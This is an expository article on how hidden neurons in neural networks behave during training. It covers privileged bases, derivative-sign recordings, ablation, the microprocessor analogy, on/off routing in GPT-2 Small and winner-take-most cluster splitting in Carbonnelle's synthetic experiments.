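| Input A: pre-activations | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Input A: output without φ | 5 | 5 |
| Input A: output with ReLU | 6 | 5 |
| Input B: pre-activations | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| Input B: output without φ | −5 | −5 |
| Input B: output with ReLU | 1 | 0 |

Without φ, the rotation leaves the output unchanged for every input, but ReLU changes the output in a way that no other outgoing weights can repair. For example, if the original pre-activations on input B double to (−4, 2), the original output rises from 1 to 2, but both rotated neurons stay at 0.

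The neurons of a linear layer are therefore arbitrary axes. Training doesn't change this if the starting weights favour no direction, as when they come from a Gaussian distribution, because plain gradient descent on a rotated linear layer gives the same result, rotated. In a ReLU layer, φ acts on each neuron separately, so neurons can be reordered or rescaled but not mixed.

Much of the objection fails because the loss depends on individual neurons through the activation function φ, even though the update rule makes no reference to them. The slope φ′ also links the gradients of a neuron's incoming weights. When a ReLU neuron is inactive on an example, that example contributes nothing to the gradient for any of those weights.

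Directions that a function singles out in this way form a "privileged basis". *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) describes them as an "absolute frame" around which a layer's activations may organize. The algebra shows that the neuron axes differ from other directions, but experiments are needed to determine whether that difference affects training.

One test uses network dissection, which counts how many neurons in a layer match concepts on a fixed list. Earlier researchers had found that the count fell as they gradually rotated a layer of the image classifier AlexNet away from its neuron axes. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) applied the method to two other image classifiers after removing the nonlinear function from the layers it tested. As the argument predicts, rotation no longer lowered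 the count, and these layers also had far fewer matching neurons even before rotation.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a harsher test. The researchers applied a random rotation to the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then repeated this layer by layer through the network. They concluded that arbitrary directions cannot replace the neurons' own, even when the later layers can adapt. They also found that the neurons of separately trained networks line up poorly, so a direction that matters in one network may not recur in another.

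Activations do not always align with privileged directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measured how activations spread around such directions and found that, depending on the nonlinear function, they gather either along the directions or as far from them as possible. If activations lie far from the neuron axes, studying one neuron at a time describes the activations poorly.

In the Louvain experiments, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also trained their digit classifier without any nonlinear function, and the derivatives still kept steady signs. In that version, neurons differ from other axes mainly because dropout switches off random neurons during training. Steady signs may therefore be common to many directions in a layer, so on their own they are weak evidence that neurons are special.

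### Recording, ablating and comparing

Recording a neuron during training shows what changes, when, and how steadily, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. A neuron might separate sevens from all other digits perfectly and still have outgoing weights close to zero.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a neuron. The experimenter silences the neuron, usually after training, and measures how much performance drops. DeepMind (2018), which deleted neurons singly and in groups, took the idea from decades of neuroscience experiments on damage. A large drop shows that the network depends on the neuron, but not what the neuron contributes or how training produced it. A drop of zero is harder to interpret, because another neuron with the same role can compensate for the silenced one.

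Comparing neurons across runs tests whether a neuron is an accident of the starting weights. If networks trained from different seeds all contain a neuron that is active on the same inputs, the data and the architecture probably account for it. But a neuron could recur in every run and still be useless. The lack of a match is also inconclusive, since another network may have spread the same information over several neurons.

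Showing that training follows a neuron-level mechanism, and that this mechanism matters and is general, therefore requires all three experiments. The Louvain group's recordings provide one of them.

### One neuron or the whole population?

Simon and colleagues expect theory to come mainly from averages. They write that researchers can measure anything in a network, but that the quantities obeying simple laws are typically aggregates over many weights and examples, such as the test loss.

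They also have a mathematical reason for ignoring individual neurons. As a layer's width goes to infinity, a theory often needs only the distribution of its neurons, meaning the share with weights in each range. If a layer's output is the average of its neurons' contributions, removing one neuron out of ten can change the output a lot, but removing one out of 10,000 usually makes almost no difference.

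Their pessimism about tracking every weight of a large network doesn't automatically extend to neurons, because a network has far fewer neurons than weights. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has eight billion parameters but fewer than half a million hidden neurons. The argument from infinite width is more serious, because it applies directly to neurons.

Even so, a distribution of neurons can have a lot of structure. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a network with three. In rich training, with the larger network's output multiplied by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons. A theory of this case has to include these groups, though it can ignore which neurons ended up in each. In a network trained on photographs, researchers have to examine individual neurons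 to identify the groups.

The averages would fail if a few neurons had an outsized influence on the output. They may also fail because a hidden neuron's weights reflect every update since the start of training. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make a similar point about brains. They argue that the comparison with a gas fails partly because past events affect gas atoms only briefly, while a brain cell may carry effects from as far back as birth.

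Simon and colleagues still see a role for studying a network's parts. They propose a division of labour between a physics of networks, which they call "learning mechanics", and a biology, which is mechanistic interpretability. Learning mechanics would be quantitative, but on its own too low-level to explain what anything in a network means. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal mechanisms behind a trained network's behaviour and is still mostly qualitative. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argue for this kind of work, saying that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms.

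The biologists would find phenomena for the physicists to explain. For example, experiments showed that networks trained on modular arithmetic represent numbers as waves, and theorists then tried to explain why. The physicists would test assumptions that the biologists rely on, such as that a mechanism is located in one small part of a network, and explain how mechanisms form during training. The Louvain experiments combine both approaches, since they examine single parts, as biologists do, but also follow training to find a numerical regularity, as physicists do.

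### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Even complete recordings of every part of a system may not lead to an understanding of it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate each of its 3,510 transistors. They used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, in place of an animal's behaviour, and simulated ten seconds of each.

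Engineers already understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with circuits such as adders and registers, which each hold a single number. The adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this the methods would recover.

They disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. The researchers say it would be "grossly misleading" to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, so knowing which games fail without a transistor gives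 only indirect evidence of which operation it serves.

The recordings were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, much as some cells in the visual system respond to particular stimuli. The researchers showed five of these transistors and knew that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip also had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation.

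Other methods got part of the answer. One tested whether a region's past activity helps predict another region's activity. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. When the researchers reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. No method recovered the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, or how transistors make up gates and gates make up adders.

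Jonas and Kording partly blame their experiments. They only simulated the games starting up, which involves many computations at once. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had also controlled exactly which code the chip was running. A better theory would have helped too, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them.

### Replies to the experiment

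In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster answers that Jonas and Kording left out stimulation, in which the experimenter sets a part's inputs and watches its output. Stimulating one transistor would soon reveal how it works. Stimulating small groups of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and stimulating larger groups would reveal the adders. This would probably work on the chip, which is built from such modules, but Benster admits that nobody knows whether the brain is. The same doubt applies to hidden neurons. Researchers already have the exact formula for one neuron, so the difficulty starts with groups of neurons.

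Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, argue that disabling one part at a time can give misleading results. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that played *Space Invaders* and scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 had almost no effect on the score. Yet cutting one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection. Presumably the neuron without its loop sent harmful signals to the rest of the network, which it couldn't do when silenced.

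They then silenced many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that here means the average loss in score from silencing the neuron when a random set of others is already silent. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. The result comes from a tiny, evolved network, so it doesn't show how often single ablations mislead in networks trained by gradient descent. But it shows that they can mislead badly even in a neural network, and even when the experimenter tests every part.

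*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a goal for neuroscience that combines interventions with compression. A successful account must be a short and faithful summary of the system, so a stored simulation of the whole system does not qualify. By this standard, 70 million recorded values for one neuron are data that still need an explanation.

### What carries over to networks

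*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the lesson of the microprocessor to AI with little change. It argues that current interpretability methods repeat the neuroscientists' mistake by mapping correlations in systems whose built-in design assumptions nobody specified. One of its examples is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a network into another and checks how the output changes. The criticism is only partly fair, because activation patching is an intervention and so tests more than correlation.

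The warnings about evidence do carry over to hidden neurons. A neuron that is active on pictures of dogs may have as little to do with recognizing dogs as those five transistors had to do with brightness. A neuron that is necessary for one task may also serve many others. Engineers understand the chip in terms of modules that contain many transistors, so a single neuron may also be too small a unit for understanding a network.

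The biggest difference is that the chip never learned anything. Its designers fixed each transistor's role, so Jonas and Kording could study only the finished product. A network's training can be repeated with one thing changed, such as the seed, the labels or the nonlinear function. To test whether hidden neurons neglect certain images because ReLU has zero slope there, researchers can train the same network with another function and see whether the neglect disappears. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer made similar comparisons by training their classifier with ReLU, with a sigmoid and with no nonlinear function. Researchers can also choose the data, and so isolate one task much more cleanly than a video game does.

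The chip had the advantage of a known right answer, which networks lack. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that not knowing the answer can also help, because people who know it in advance may steer a method towards it without noticing. Lindsay proposes treating the result of any analysis as a hypothesis, using it to predict the outcome of a new experiment, and then running that experiment. Such tests are slow or impossible in most brains but easy in artificial networks, where experimenters can also intervene during training.

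Two years after Kording's microprocessor study, he and Lillicrap advised neuroscientists to ask how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works. They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. They expected networks that recognize objects to be similarly hard to summarize, because most of what such networks contain comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary facts.

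Their advice is a reason to record neurons during training rather than analyse them afterwards. The recordings may lead to a short account of how hidden neurons change, but perhaps not of everything the neurons end up responding to.

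## What does a single neuron do during training?

In the Louvain recordings, the derivative ∂L/∂a at a given neuron kept the same sign throughout training for most images. The sign was negative for about half of the images and positive for the others. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer concluded that hidden neurons behave like binary classifiers, which sort inputs into two groups. Much, but not all, of this pattern follows from the chain rule and a handful of weights that keep their signs.

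### The digit experiment

The ReLU, sigmoid and linear versions of the digit classifier each trained for 50 passes through the data in batches of 128 images. The learning rate was 0.1 for the ReLU version, 1 for the sigmoid version and 0.001 for the linear version. Dropout turned off a random half of the neurons in each hidden layer at every training step.

Every ten batches, a separate process recorded ∂L/∂a for the 30,000 images at a few randomly selected neurons. For each neuron and image, the researchers then averaged the sign over all the recordings:

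average derivative sign = (1/T) Σₜ sign(∂L/∂a)ₜ

Here T is the number of recordings, at most 2,350. A value of −1 means more activation would have lowered the loss on that image at every recording, and +1 means it would have raised the loss every time. A value of 0.9 means the derivative was positive in 95% of the recordings. If each sign were a coin toss, nearly all the averages would lie within 0.06 of zero.

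The paper shows histograms for six neurons, one from each hidden layer of each version. In all six, most images sit at +1 or −1, in two groups of nearly equal size.

The signs may be a little less steady than they appear, because the researchers averaged only the nonzero derivatives. Once the network classifies an image correctly and with high confidence, the derivative becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The average for an image that the network learned early may therefore cover only the first part of training.

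### Two groups that only partly separate

An update that raises a neuron's activation on one image can lower it on another, so the activation may never change in the direction that would lower the loss on a given image. To check whether it did, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer labelled images with a negative average sign "high" and images with a positive one "low". They then plotted the pre-activations of both groups during training for one second-layer neuron in each version of the network.

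In all three neurons, the groups moved apart during training but still overlapped at the end. This is not surprising, because a neuron computes only a weighted sum of its inputs, and each group can contain several different digits.

At the end of training, the ReLU neuron separated "high" from "low" far more accurately among images with positive pre-activations than among images with negative ones. The researchers explain this by ReLU's zero slope for negative pre-activations, which lets the weights adapt to the images that activate the neuron, while other neurons in the layer may handle the rest. They call this "subtask creation".

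They saw something similar in a sigmoid neuron whose pre-activations were all negative. The sigmoid's slope is 0.105 at a pre-activation of −2 but 0.0066 at −5. With the same input and ∂L/∂a, an image at −5 therefore changes the weights about a sixteenth as much as an image at −2.

Subtask creation is plausible, but the difference in accuracy is weak evidence for it. When two overlapping groups have different averages, the highest values usually come mostly from the group with the higher average. A ReLU neuron that is active on a minority of images could therefore sort those images well even if the inactive ones had influenced its weights throughout training. Applying the same cutoff to a neuron in the linear version, where no image loses its influence, would show how much of the difference comes from ReLU.

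A steady derivative also doesn't guarantee that activation moves in the direction it indicates. In later experiments, Carbonnelle found groups of images that lost activation even though their derivatives stayed negative. This pattern is called winner-take-most, and Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026) analyse it further in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*.

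If neurons learn to sort images, their incoming weights should turn away from their starting direction. *An experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging during backpropagation-based training* describes a follow-up in which the group measured this turning for whole layers, as the cosine distance between a layer's starting weights and its later ones. This distance was consistently related to how well a network generalized. The relationship makes the distance useful to measure, but it doesn't confirm that neurons are binary classifiers, since weights could turn just as far for other reasons.

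### Why the signs hold steady with one output

In a network with a single sigmoid output, steady signs at the last hidden layer follow almost directly from the chain rule. Let q be the output, y the correct answer (0 or 1), and v the weight from the hidden neuron to the output neuron. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output neuron's pre-activation is q − y, so

∂L/∂a = (q − y) · v

Since q always lies strictly between 0 and 1, q − y is negative for every example of class 1 and positive for every example of class 0, however well the network is doing. If v is positive, more activation would lower the loss on every example of class 1 and raise it on every example of class 0. If v is negative, the reverse holds. Training can shrink the derivative, but it can reverse the derivative's sign only by reversing the sign of v. As long as v keeps its sign, the average derivative sign of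 every example is exactly +1 or −1.

These thousands of signs therefore stay the same as long as one weight, v, keeps its sign. It usually should, because training tends to reinforce that sign. If v is positive and the neuron uses ReLU, updates tend to raise the neuron's activation on class 1 and lower it on class 0. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is (q − y) · a, so examples of class 1 push v up and examples of class 0 push it down, each in proportion to the neuron's activation. As the activation shifts towards class 1, the upward push gets relatively stronger. A small weight can still change sign early in training, before this feedback becomes strong enough to prevent it.

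Carbonnelle's later experiments used this type of network, with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and one sigmoid output. One task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The derivative signs followed the two classes throughout training, as the formula requires. Carbonnelle recorded 50 neurons and displayed the ten with the largest outgoing weights. Those weights are also the least likely to have changed sign late in training.

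### More than two classes

A classifier with ten classes normally ends in a softmax, which turns the ten outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Let qₖ be the probability of class k, vₖ the hidden neuron's weight to that class, and y the correct class. With the usual loss, −ln(q_y), the derivative is

∂L/∂a = Σₖ qₖvₖ − v_y = −(1 − q_y) · (v_y − m)

where m is the average of the neuron's weights to the wrong classes, each weighted by the probability that the network currently gives to that class. The derivative is negative exactly when the weight to the correct class is above m. Unlike in the two-class case, the sign can now change while all of the neuron's outgoing weights stay the same, because m depends on which wrong classes look likely.

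Take a neuron with weights of 1.0 to class A, 0.2 to class B and −0.8 to class C, and four examples to which the network gives these probabilities:

| Correct class | Probabilities of A, B, C | Weight to the correct class | m | ∂L/∂a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| C | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| B, partly mistaken for A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
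| B, partly mistaken for C | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.44 | −0.32 |

For an example of class A, m is an average of 0.2 and −0.8, so it can never reach 1.0 and the derivative is always negative. For an example of class C, the derivative is always positive. Only for class B can the derivative have either sign. It is positive when A receives more than 56% of the probability that the network gives to wrong classes, and negative when A receives less. If the weight to B were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 94%, and the derivative for examples of class B would nearly always be negative, as it is for class A.

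The same reasoning applies to ten classes. The classes with the highest and lowest weights have fixed signs, those close to either extreme rarely switch sign, and only those near the middle switch easily. An image whose average derivative sign is far from ±1 should therefore usually belong to a digit whose weight is near the middle. Researchers could check this with the existing type of recording.

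The same arithmetic may explain why the two groups are about equal in size. Early in training, the network gives all ten digits roughly the same probability. The derivative is then negative for digits whose weight is above the mean of the ten weights. With random starting weights, that is five digits on average. If the weights mostly stay on the same side of the mean, the images will divide roughly in half whatever the neuron ends up detecting.

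### The first hidden layer

For neurons further from the output, the derivative is more complicated. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, a study of deep neural networks (DNNs) with ReLU, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) write it as a sum over all paths from the neuron to the outputs. If every neuron along a path is active, the path contributes the product of its weights and the gap between prediction and label at the output where it ends. Otherwise it contributes nothing. In the digit classifier, each first-layer neuron has 5,120 paths to the outputs, through 512 second-layer neurons and ten output neurons, and which of them contribute varies from image to image.

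Suppose a first-layer neuron feeds two ReLU neurons, P with weight 1 and Q with weight 2, and these feed a sigmoid output with weights 1 and −1. For an example with label y = 1 and output q = 0.6, q − y is −0.4. If only P is active, the derivative at the first-layer neuron is −0.4 × 1 × 1 = −0.4. If only Q is active, it is −0.4 × 2 × (−1) = 0.8. The derivative at this neuron can therefore have opposite signs for two examples of the same class. Its sign for a single example can also change during training when P or Q switches on or off, even if no weight changes sign.

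The linear version of the digit classifier has no such switches, so every path is always open, apart from dropout. The paths from a first-layer neuron to a given digit therefore add up to one effective weight, which is the same for all images. The softmax formula then applies to the first layer too, with effective weights in place of v.

This greatly reduces the evidence in the six histograms. The formula accounts for most of the steadiness in four of the neurons, because three are in the last hidden layer and the fourth is in the first layer of the linear network. The other two are in the first layers of the ReLU and sigmoid versions. Their signs could have flipped repeatedly as the second layer changed, but for most images they did not, an empirical finding that the chain rule alone does not explain.

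This evidence covers only two neurons and uses handwritten digits, which are easy for a network to learn. On harder images, the wrong classes to which the network gives high probability may keep changing, and the derivative signs may be less steady. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer called their evidence preliminary and wrote that their claim needed further validation. The natural next step is to compute the average derivative sign for all 512 first-layer neurons, in several runs and on several datasets, and report how many images keep their sign.

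### What the on/off states reveal

In the abstract of their 2018 manuscript, *Discovering the mechanics of hidden neurons*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also claim that the blurred division into two groups contains the core information a trained network uses for its predictions at test time. Two later studies provide good support for a similar claim, but they divide images by whether a neuron is on (active) or off, rather than by derivative signs. The two divisions don't match exactly, because the "high" and "low" groups still overlap after training and some "high" images leave the neuron off.

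Davel and colleagues trained ReLU networks of various sizes on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing pictures. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each, most neurons in the first two layers were on for some images of each of several digits. Deeper neurons were on for either nearly all images of a given digit or none.

To measure this change, they recorded which neurons in a layer were on for each test image and calculated the perplexity of these patterns within each class. Perplexity is the exponential of the entropy of the pattern frequencies. For a class of 1,000 images, it is 1 if all the images produce the same pattern, 4 if they divide equally among four patterns, and 1,000 if every image has its own pattern. In networks that were wide and deep enough, perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers, then dropped sharply and stayed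 close to 1. The drop was more gradual for clothing than for digits.

The researchers then turned each neuron into a small classifier. From the training images, they estimated how often the neuron is on for each class, then combined these estimates across a layer as if the neurons were independent. A second version used pre-activation values instead of on/off states. In the later layers of a network with six hidden layers trained on clothing images, the two versions were about equally accurate, and both at least matched the network itself. The sign of a pre-activation already gives the on/off state, so its size added almost nothing in those layers. Size did help in the first layer, where a classifier that used both kinds of information beat one that used only on/off states.

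Davel and colleagues trained their networks with the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight. They report that optimizers without this adaptation, such as plain SGD, generally led to more varied patterns, as did batch normalization and noise in the training data. The overall trends remained in these cases and also when the researchers replaced ReLU with a sigmoid and counted a neuron as on when its output exceeded 0.5. With the sigmoid, however, the pre-activations did slightly better than the on/off states in deeper layers.

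Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, asked how few on/off states are enough. They trained networks on 55,000 digits until they made no errors on the training images. For each layer, they then built a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, in which every question asks whether a particular neuron is on. For a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, averaged over three seeds, they found:

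| Hidden layer | Different on/off patterns | Questions in the tree | Tree's accuracy on test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60 |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67 |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47 |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85 |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81 |

Networks of this width with one to ten hidden layers themselves scored from 97.82% to 98.19%. A tree needs at least nine questions to tell ten digits apart, so the tree for the last layer is as small as possible. The on/off states of at most nine of the 100 neurons are enough to nearly match the whole network. Even when Mouton and Davel kept only the roughly 15 patterns that each covered at least 1,000 training images, the tree classified 95.75% of the test images correctly.

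When the patterns fail to separate different digits, the errors are understandable. In the fifth layer of a narrower network, with 20 neurons per layer, four oddly drawn fives had the same pattern as 3,221 threes.

So for small images, on/off states in the deeper layers contain nearly all the information needed to identify the class. They contain much less in the first layer, where the steady derivative signs are also hardest to explain. The trees don't show that the network uses only these states, because each layer receives the full activations of the previous layer.

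### On/off neurons in a language model

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) looked for on/off behaviour in the hidden neurons of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Each of the model's twelve layers contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 3,072 hidden neurons. Their nonlinear function is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Balogh ran 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) through the trained model and counted a neuron as on if its activation was above 0.1. The study did not track how the neurons changed during training.

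For each token, Balogh measured how far the output of a layer's MLP was from the best linear approximation. In the last layer, seven neurons were on for most of the tokens where the approximation worked well and off for most of those where it worked worst. Neuron 2123 did the opposite. It was on for 0.5% of tokens when all seven were on and 94.7% when all seven were off. The MLP's output was also 2.8 times as large when all seven were off as when all seven were on. Balogh calls this "binary routing", meaning that on/off states indicate whether a token needs nonlinear processing, while the signals remain continuous.

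The main control compared these eight neurons with 1,000 random sets, each made up of seven neurons that were often on and one that was rarely on. Neuron 2123's rate changed by 94 percentage points between the other seven neurons all being off and all being on. The largest change in any random set was 53.5 points. However, Balogh had picked the eight neurons out of 3,072 because they differed most between the two types of token, and the random sets were not chosen that way, so some of the gap must come from the selection.

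The paper's "mutual exclusivity" scores are less impressive than they look. Neuron 2123 scores 93% to 98% with each of the seven, meaning that when at least one of the pair is on, usually only one is. But two unrelated neurons can also score high if one of them is rarely on. The pair that scored 95.7% would score 89% if the two neurons were independent, and 220 of the 1,000 random sets had a higher average than the real neurons.

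Balogh also used eight of the layer's neurons to predict which tokens were among the quarter that most needed nonlinear processing. Always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. On/off states gave 79.2% accuracy and full activations gave 78.8%. Balogh takes this as a sign that on/off states lose essentially nothing, but neither version did much better than always answering "no", so there was little information to lose. On/off states did worse when the task was to predict the size of the MLP's output, explaining 22% of the variance compared with 36% for full activations.

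The ablation results are more convincing. Balogh removed the last layer's MLP output and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Perplexity, here the exponential of the model's average loss, rose by 43.3% on tokens where all seven neurons were off and by 10.1% where all seven were on. The neurons' on/off states therefore indicate how much the MLP matters for a token. But neuron 2123 does not control the routing, since silencing it alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%.

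The pattern was absent from an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small. It was also absent from GPT-2 Medium and much weaker in GPT-2 Large. Balogh suggests that a small model may develop sharp switches only because it has too few neurons for smoother alternatives. The larger models don't fairly test that idea, because Balogh examined the neurons with the same numbers as in the small model, and those numbers are arbitrary. Balogh acknowledges this and leaves the search for each model's own switching neurons to future work.

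## How do neurons divide the work among themselves?

A ReLU neuron learns only from the examples that activate it, so the neurons in a layer could end up handling different parts of a task. To test this, Carbonnelle built an artificial dataset in which each class consists of 15 separate groups of examples. Each neuron studied followed the winner-take-most pattern within one class. During training, the groups that activated it most came to activate it more, while the groups that activated it least came to activate it less.

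### Thirty patterns in noise

The dataset, SynthClust, contains lists of 500 numbers. Carbonnelle made 30 patterns, each with five ones and 495 zeros, and no two patterns have a one in the same place. Fifteen patterns belong to class 1 and fifteen to class 0. Each example is one of these patterns with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 added to every entry. Each pattern has 500 training examples and 200 test examples, which form a cluster around it. The labels give each example's class but not its cluster.

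Carbonnelle's one-layer network of 1,000 ReLU neurons without biases could solve the task in two different ways. One is to add up the 75 entries that class 1's patterns use and subtract the 75 that class 0's patterns use. Without noise, every example would score +5 or −5. But the combined noise from the 150 entries has a standard deviation of about 4.9, so this rule misclassifies about 15% of examples, and no other linear rule does better.

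The other way is to check for each pattern separately. The noise in a sum of five entries has a standard deviation of 0.9, so choosing the pattern with the largest sum gives the right class more than 99.9% of the time. This requires a nonlinear network in which different neurons respond to different patterns. Carbonnelle's network classified 96.1% of the test examples correctly, so it must have learned much more than the linear rule.

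### Winners and losers

In each of the ten most influential neurons that Carbonnelle recorded, the average pre-activations of one class's clusters moved apart during training. The higher averages increased and the lower ones decreased, while the other class's clusters stayed together. Some neurons ended up separating clusters of the same class more strongly than they separated the two classes, although the labels distinguish only between classes.

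The same thing happened in Carbonnelle's two-class digit task. The network reached 98% test accuracy, and its most influential neurons separated digits within one of the two classes.

The class that splits is always the one whose average derivative sign is negative, so the losing clusters move against their own derivatives.

### What pushes the losers down

Carbonnelle's explanation starts from the fact that a neuron's gradient is a sum over examples. If a neuron has a positive outgoing weight, more activation favors class 1 over class 0. In the first few updates, most examples push the neuron's incoming weights in similar directions. The patterns they share add up and their noise largely cancels, so the weights rise at the entries that class 1 uses and fall at those that class 0 uses.

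Carbonnelle calls an example difficult if it overlaps more with the other class's patterns than with those of its own class. Given the dataset's design, about 15% of the examples should be difficult, and these are the same ones that the linear rule gets wrong. As the network learns the easy examples, their derivatives shrink. The loss on the difficult examples rises at first, and by about the sixth update it makes up half of the total.

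From then on, the difficult examples strongly influence the gradient and push it in the wrong direction. To correct a difficult example of class 1, gradient descent adds a multiple of that example to the neuron's weights. But the example contains more of class 0's patterns than of class 1's, so the update favours class 0's clusters overall. To correct a difficult example of class 0, gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it, which lowers class 1's clusters more than class 0's.

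ReLU protects some clusters from this push. If a cluster of class 1 has a high average pre-activation, most of its examples activate the neuron and contribute to its gradient. When the difficult examples pull this average down, the loss on the cluster's other examples rises and their gradients pull it back up. If the average is low, few of the cluster's examples activate the neuron, so their gradients do little to counter the push. As the average falls, more examples become inactive.

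Chance determines which clusters begin with an advantage. If the starting weights are random and centred on zero, a typical neuron is initially active for about 67% of the examples in the luckiest of a class's 15 clusters and about 33% in the unluckiest. Training turns this modest lead into a clear separation. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified network, in which each ReLU neuron specializes in one cluster, determined by the neuron's random starting direction.

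A neuron that pushes several clusters of class 1 down gets them wrong. The network can tolerate this because other neurons started with different weights and favour different clusters. If one of 1,000 neurons gets a cluster wrong, many others will almost certainly get it right.

### Why only one class splits

The two classes respond differently to a push in the wrong direction, which for class 1 is down. As a class 1 cluster sinks, fewer of its examples activate the neuron, so the cluster has less influence on the neuron's gradient and sinks further.

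When a class 0 cluster moves up, which is the wrong direction for that class, it activates the neuron on more examples, and the gradients from all of them push the cluster back down. This corrects the disturbance, so class 0's clusters stay together. In a neuron with a negative outgoing weight, the classes swap roles.

This account fits what Carbonnelle observed, but the thesis presents it as intuition rather than proof. The main direct evidence is that the losing clusters begin to fall at about the sixth update, just when the difficult examples come to account for as much of the loss as the easy ones. Carbonnelle also cites a study of ordinary image classifiers by Ziheng Jiang and colleagues, in which accuracy on the least typical training images fell during the first passes through the data. This suggests that the gradients of typical and atypical images conflict in real networks too, though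 it doesn't show that the conflict splits clusters within a neuron.

### Three ablations

Carbonnelle tested what winner-take-most depends on by removing one condition at a time. One network had no ReLU, another had a single hidden neuron, and a third trained on examples with a noise level of 0.1 instead of 0.4. In all three, the clusters of a class stayed together and hidden neurons only separated the two classes. Test accuracy fell to between 80% and 84%. Peiffer and colleagues describe all three conditions as necessary.

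The ablations are good evidence that these ingredients matter for winner-take-most in this setup, but the drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that winner-take-most makes the full network accurate. A network without ReLU can only compute a linear rule. A network with one hidden neuron is effectively limited to a linear rule too, because its output depends on a single weighted sum. Neither could have scored above about 85%, whatever happened to its clusters during training.

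The low-noise ablation bears most directly on the role of difficult examples. At a noise level of 0.1, fewer than one of the 15,000 examples is expected to be difficult, which could explain why the clusters no longer split. But a linear rule also gets almost every training example right at that noise level, so fitting them doesn't require treating the clusters separately. (The network's low test accuracy must therefore come from test examples noisier than the training examples.) A cleaner experiment would keep the noise at 0.4 and delete only the difficult examples. If the clusters still split, Carbonnelle's explanation would be wrong.

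A network can generalize worse when more of its training examples are difficult. Peiffer and colleagues also trained a network at a noise level of 1.2, where about 37% of examples should be difficult by the same definition. It memorized its training examples and treated the patterns quite differently from the network trained at 0.4. Networks trained with moderate noise, around 0.4, generalized better across test noise levels from 0.1 to 1.2.

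These ablations used all the training examples for every update, rather than the small random batches of ordinary SGD. The optimizer was Layca, a variant of gradient descent that Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer designed to control how far a layer's weights turn at each step. Carbonnelle chose it because it made the experiments easier to design and tune. Small batches add noise, and it would be useful to know whether the same clusters still win with that noise.

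### Less data, more layers, slower learning

Carbonnelle then varied the setup in ways that are known to affect generalization in ordinary networks:

| Setup | Training examples | Test accuracy (%) | Separation of clusters within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 15,000 | 96.1 | Strong |
| One hidden layer | 1,500 | 80.98 | Weaker |
| The same, with random inputs set to zero | 1,500 | 88.57 | Stronger again |
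| The same, after pre-training | 1,500 | 88.13 | Already strong at the start |
| Five hidden layers | 15,000 | 97.68 | Clear in the first three layers |
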